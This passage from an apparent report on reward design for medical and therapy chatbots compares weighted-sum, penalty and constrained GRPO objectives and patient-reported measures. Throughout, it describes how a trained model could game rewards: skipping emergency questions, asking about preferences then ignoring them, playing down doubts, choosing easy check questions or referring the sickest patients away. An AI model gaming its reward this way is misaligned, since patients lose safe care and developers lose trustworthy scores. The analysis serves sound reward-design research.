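The simplest objective is a weighted sum of scores, but a gain in one score can then offset a failure in another. *TherapyGym* (2026) uses such a reward for therapy chatbots. It adds up scores for nine skills, each marked from 0 to 6 and then divided by 6, and subtracts 0.1 for each of four kinds of unsafe behaviour. One extra mark for one skill adds about 0.17, so a conversation with an unsafe reply can outscore a safe one that is slightly less skilful.

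The same thing can happen in a medical consultation. In an invented example, a warehouse worker with back pain that shoots down one leg consults two models. Both correctly conclude that a slipped disc is pressing on a nerve.

The first model is kind, asks how he is coping and helps him choose between treatments. But it never asks about numbness between his legs or trouble urinating, or tells him to go to hospital if either starts. These symptoms are red flags for cauda equina syndrome, in which pressure on the nerves at the base of the spine can cause permanent incontinence unless surgeons operate quickly. The second model asks about both symptoms and gives the warning. It explains the plan just as clearly, but is brisk and shows little interest in his preferences.

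| | Weight | Kind consultation | Brisk consultation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.40 | 1 | 1 |
| Asking and warning about the emergency | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| The patient's preferences | 0.15 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Understanding of the plan | 0.15 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Respect | 0.15 | 1 | 0.4 |
| *Diagnosis-only reward* | | 1 | 1 |
| *Weighted sum* | | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| *Constrained objective* | | 0.82, but breaks the limit | 0.64, within the limit |

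A diagnosis-only reward gives the two consultations the same score. The weighted sum scores the kind one 0.03 higher, and even that small lead would be enough for GRPO to make the model less likely to ask about the emergency. The constrained objective scores only the other four terms and makes asking about the emergency a constraint, so the kind consultation's higher score can't make up for failing to ask.

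A consultation that was kind and covered the emergency would rank first under both the weighted sum and the constrained objective. The choice between them matters when the model hasn't yet learned to do both, or when a penalty for each question discourages it from trying.

#### Making the penalty larger

In this example, the developer could fix the weighted sum by raising the weight for the emergency above 0.18. But two other consultations might differ by more than that on the remaining terms. To rule out every such trade, the penalty has to outweigh everything else combined. Geng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ProMedical*, build their reward this way:

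r = min(S₁ + αS₂, 1 + β) − λS₃

S₁ is the weighted share of essential points that an answer covers, S₂ is the number of extra merits such as empathy, and S₃ is the number of safety violations. The settings α and β control how much the merits can add. Because λ is at least 1 + β, an answer scores 0 or less if it has a violation and 0 or more if it doesn't. Training an 8-billion-parameter model this way improved its safety compliance by 21.7% and its accuracy by 22.3% on the researchers' own benchmark.

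The penalty that Geng and colleagues describe as a hard constraint is one only for a single answer, because training raises the average score over many answers. Suppose β is 0.2 and λ is 1.2, and the model picks up a habit that adds 0.2 to every answer's score but causes a violation in one answer out of ten. The habit raises the average score by 0.2 and the violations lower it by 0.12, so training encourages the habit. *Cognitive Policy-Driven LLM for Diagnosis and Intervention of Cognitive Distortions* (2026), which adds a penalty for unsafe replies to people in distress, acknowledges that a finite penalty doesn't guarantee safety in the worst case.

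ResidencyRL's largest penalties are as big as the highest score a consultation can earn. But after training, the model recommended something harmful in 16.5% of the difficult cases, down from 21.5%, and failed to ask a critical question in 43.5%. The model could learn little from the penalties for missed questions and red flags because they applied only to cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, which made up about 2% of the training mixture.

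### Limiting how often a failure happens

A developer can instead state how often a failure may happen and let the training program work out the penalty. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, adapt GRPO for this purpose. In its basic form, the method subtracts λ from the score of every conversation with the failure, and after each update it changes λ to

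max(0, λ + η(f − d))

where f is the recent failure rate, d is the highest rate the developer will accept and η sets how fast λ can change. While failures are too common, the penalty keeps growing. Once they are rare enough, it shrinks, and training can concentrate on the scored terms.

In the warehouse worker's case, the kind consultation scores 0.18 higher than the brisk one on the scored terms. Suppose half of the model's attempts fail to cover the emergency, d is 0.01 and η is 0.1. Then λ rises by 0.049 per update and passes 0.18 after four updates. From then on, training favours the brisk consultation, unless the model learns to be kind and ask the questions too.

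GRPO's division by the standard deviation can interfere with this. In the earlier example of a dangerous disease that affected 2% of patients, it meant that a larger penalty would have made no difference. Girgis and colleagues avoid this by dividing each component by its own standard deviation before applying the weights. The policy in that example would then learn to ask once the weight on missed diseases was more than 50 times the weight on questions. In a simple grid game, simulated driving and mathematics, their method kept closer to the chosen limits than applying the weights first, but they didn't test it on medical conversations.

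Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in medicine in *GPAgentBench-2K*. They built a simulation from 2,428 real primary care records, in which a model questions a patient, orders examinations and tests, and then treats the patient or refers them to a specialist. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model two ways, with an ordinary combined reward and with limits.

| Training | Correct diagnoses | Needed referrals missed | Unnecessary referrals |
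|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO with one combined reward | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with limits | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

The version with limits did better than ordinary GRPO on all three measures. But it missed only three fewer of the 201 needed referrals, which could easily be chance, and making 82.1% of them is nowhere near safe. Chen and colleagues capped the safety penalty to keep training stable, so it could stop rising while the failures continued.

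#### Limits that need a partner

A model can meet almost any single limit by making more of the opposite error. Of the 16 existing models that Chen and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest diagnostic accuracy, at 70.0%, but it missed 67.2% of the needed referrals. Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3%, but it failed to treat 71.8% of the patients whom a general practitioner could have managed, mostly because it referred them. An objective that limits missed emergencies should therefore also limit false alarms, and one that requires warnings should cap their number.

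The limit also can't be zero if the model has to learn it from experience. Qiao and colleagues cap a model's total score on MedConsultBench if even one of its treatment plans contains a dangerous drug error. That rule can be used to rank finished models, but a model in training has to make some mistakes before it can learn from them. The developer can come closer to "never" for failures that a program can recognise, such as many drug interactions, by having the program block the message before the patient sees it. No program can reliably detect that the model has left out a question it should have asked.

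### What patients can report

For several of the seven elements, the patient is the best judge of whether the consultation succeeded. Researchers have developed short questionnaires to collect patients' judgments, but they designed them to evaluate doctors, not to train a model that adapts to whatever earns a high score.

#### The CARE measure

Patients use the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) Measure to rate a practitioner from 1 to 5 on ten points. *Determinants of patient enablement at primary health care centres in central Ethiopia* lists these points, which include listening, understanding the patient's concerns, explaining things and involving the patient in decisions. *Measuring empathic, person-centred communication in primary care nurses* reports that the measure's developers interviewed patients and asked for their views on each question, so that it would make sense to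 people of any social background.

Patients can fill in the ten-item questionnaire straight after a chat, so the scores would arrive in time for training. But the scores would be easy to game, because nearly all the items depend on the impression the model makes. One item is being positive, and a model could score higher on it by playing down its doubts about the diagnosis.

Models also already do well on ratings of this kind. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* pooled 13 studies of ChatGPT and found that raters scored its empathy 0.87 standard deviations higher than that of clinicians. The raters were reading text on patients' behalf, so the result may not hold for patients themselves. It is also uncertain whether CARE works for written messages. *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations* used it only as a guide for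 raters, because CARE's developers designed it for face-to-face consultations.

#### CollaboRATE

CollaboRATE measures shared decision-making with three questions. Patients rate how much effort went into helping them understand their health issues, listening to what matters most to them, and including that in choosing what to do next. *The Psychometric Properties of CollaboRATE* (Barr, Thompson and colleagues, 2014) tested it on 1,341 American adults. Each watched one of six animated consultations about a slipped disc and answered as if they were the patient.

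The average score out of 100 rose from 46.0 when the doctor included none of the three elements to 69.6 for one, 82.0 for two and 85.8 for all three. The fuller consultations were also longer, up to 8 minutes 45 seconds compared with 2 minutes 10 seconds, but length probably doesn't explain much of the rise, because the two consultations with two elements got similar scores although one was three minutes longer.

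That comparison also shows how a model could game the questions. In one of the two, the doctor explained the problem and asked what the patient wanted, then ignored the answer when choosing a treatment. He scored only about 4 points lower than the doctor who also took the answer into account. A model trained on CollaboRATE could therefore get most of the available points by asking about preferences and then recommending what it would have recommended without asking. Barr and colleagues also couldn't show that the scores were distinct from people's opinion of the doctor's technical skill.

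The questionnaire is more useful as a metric to monitor. *Translation and Psychometric Evaluation in Cancer Care of the German Version* notes that it is short enough for large surveys and reliable for comparing groups of providers. A developer could likewise use it to compare two versions of a model.

#### The Patient Enablement Instrument

Satisfaction is a poor target, partly because it may depend more on what patients expected than on the care they received. *Reliability and applicability of the Patient Enablement Instrument (PEI)* reports this argument. On the PEI, patients instead report whether the visit left them better able to understand their illness, cope with it and keep themselves healthy. It has six questions, each worth up to 2 points.

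Patients can report how enabled they feel right after a consultation, and their answers may predict how they do later. *The Patient Enablement Instrument-French version in a family practice setting* describes two Scottish studies in which patients who felt more enabled after their first consultation reported more improvement in their main complaint and well-being one and three months later. This is a correlation, and milder problems may make it easier both to feel enabled and to recover. The feeling also tends to fade, so answers collected a few weeks apart can differ (*The validity and reliability of the patient enablement instrument (PEI)*).

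Murphy, Hollinghurst and Salisbury (2018), in *Patient understanding of two commonly used patient reported outcome measures*, interviewed 20 patients in Bristol while they filled in the questionnaire. Some who described little improvement still gave high scores because they thought highly of their doctor. One patient felt no better able to cope but ticked "better" because the only alternative was "same or less" and they didn't want to suggest "less". A model could likewise score highly because patients like it, even if it helps them little.

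Combining "same" and "less" also causes a problem for training. The model gets 0 points whether a conversation leaves a patient more confused or makes no difference. A model that helped half its patients and harmed the other half would score as well as one that helped half and left the rest as they were.

#### Repeat-back checks and later health

A repeat-back check is harder for the model to game by being pleasant than any of the questionnaires, because the patient's answer can be marked right or wrong whatever she thinks of the model. The bus driver, for example, could be asked, "You're about to start your shift. Is the splint on or off?" But if the model chooses the question, it can choose an easy one or state the answer just before asking. A separate program could pick the questions from the plan after the conversation ends, and ask some of them the next day, when the patient can't copy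 the answer from a message she has just read.

Patients' health after the consultation is the hardest measure for a model to improve through wording alone, but it also takes the longest to collect. Pain after a month might be useful for comparing versions of a model, but the developer may have replaced the model by the time 12-month results are available. Most people with colds recover whatever advice they get, and many things besides the consultation affect the health of people with chronic diseases. A model could also improve its results without helping anyone, by sending the sickest patients elsewhere.

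### How much to put in the reward

Developers disagree about how much of this a reward can usefully contain.

#### Rewarding only what a program can check

One approach is to reward the diagnosis and other facts that a program can verify, and to ask for a good manner in the instructions the model gets before each conversation. The model then has no empathy judge to exploit, and the developer can change the instructions in an afternoon. Murphy and Saenz chose verifiable rewards because they allow exact measurement, though they accept that shared decision-making and the expression of uncertainty may need human judgement.

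Some of the best evidence for this position comes from *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026), which is by a different group from the one behind GPAgentBench-2K. The paper studies motivational interviewing, a style of counselling for people who are unsure about making a change, such as drinking less. When a client argues against changing, the counsellor should respect the client's view but keep the change in the conversation. The three models they started with pushed too hard in 24% to 60% of their replies and seldom gave in.

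The researchers trained the three models on pairs of replies in which the worse reply was too pushy. Only two then became more respectful of the client's view, and all three kept to the goal less well than before in every training run. Simply instructing a model to respond better made it more respectful without this loss. Model judges compared single replies, so the advantage may not last through a whole conversation.

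The main difficulty is that a reward can train a model to ignore its instructions. If the model is instructed to ask what the patient is afraid of but loses points for every question, attempts that skip the question score higher whenever the diagnosis is right with or without it. The AMIE system that patients in Boston liked also relied on instructions, but it had no medical fine-tuning that could weaken their effect. Instructions are therefore most promising for behaviour that the reward doesn't penalise, such as tone.

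#### Scoring every behaviour

The opposite position is to score everything that matters, because training may degrade whatever the reward leaves out. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) surveyed 335 people who had experienced mental health problems, and 62.7% ranked empathy first among the qualities they wanted. A developer might conclude that empathy is the quality to reward.

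The researchers trained one model on empathy alone and another on empathy and safety. They then had a language model, playing 50 different patients, compare the answers of seven models in pairs. The empathy-only model won 93.6% of its comparisons for empathy but 47.8% for safety. The model trained on both won 77.6% for empathy and 62.6% for safety, a trade-off most developers would probably accept.

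But each score added to the objective reduces the influence of the others. The model trained on empathy and safety beat the untrained model on safety by 69.8% to 29.7%. When Beikzadeh and colleagues trained models on four or five qualities plus safety, including respect for the patient's autonomy, that lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. A developer who wants to score 20 behaviours should therefore set separate limits on dangerous failures instead of including them in the total score, where they may have too little influence.

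Scoring everything also assumes that people agree on what is good. Clinicians generally preferred the fullest version to the untrained model, but their agreement on which answer was better overall was only 0.05, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This figure is low partly because the statistic falls when most votes go the same way. On safety, where the votes were more divided, agreement was still only 0.18. A model judge that matched one of these clinicians perfectly would still often disagree with the others.

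#### Training on patients' own outcomes

The third position is to reward patient outcomes instead of a list of behaviours. This is attractive because nobody needs to know in advance which parts of a conversation help. In the trial of coaching for cancer pain, researchers saw a benefit they could not explain, and a model trained on patients' pain scores might find such methods by itself. Real outcomes would also reveal problems that do not show up with simulated patients, such as people drawing the wrong conclusion from a correct answer.

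A large AI company could afford this. One pass through PCQC's cases takes about 456,000 conversations, so paying people £2 each to answer a few questions afterwards would cost about £900,000. The bigger obstacle is that GRPO compares several attempts at the same case, and a real patient can't have the same consultation eight times, because after the first she already knows about the splint. The developer would have to compare different patients, whose illnesses and circumstances may affect the outcome far more than the conversation does, or train a second model to predict outcomes and use its predictions as the reward, which would again give the policy a judge it can exploit.

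A model also makes mistakes while it is learning, and here it would make them with patients. Even a perfect measure of health would leave out patients' right to choose a treatment.

#### Using patients to check the scores

Patients' answers can be used to check the judge even if they aren't the reward. A developer could train with limits and scored terms on simulated patients, then have a few hundred real patients use the finished model and answer repeat-back questions the next day. If the judge's clarity scores are related to understanding, patients whose conversations scored higher should answer correctly more often. About 800 patients would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation as weak as 0.1. If no correlation appeared, the developer would have good reason to change the judge before training on it again.

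A correlation could still arise because some patients are easier to explain things to. The developer could test whether a new version of the model explains better by randomly assigning patients to the old or new version. If 60% answered correctly with the old version and 65% with the new one, a trial would need about 1,500 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. That is far fewer than the 92,000 per group in the earlier stroke example, and the answers would be in by the next day.
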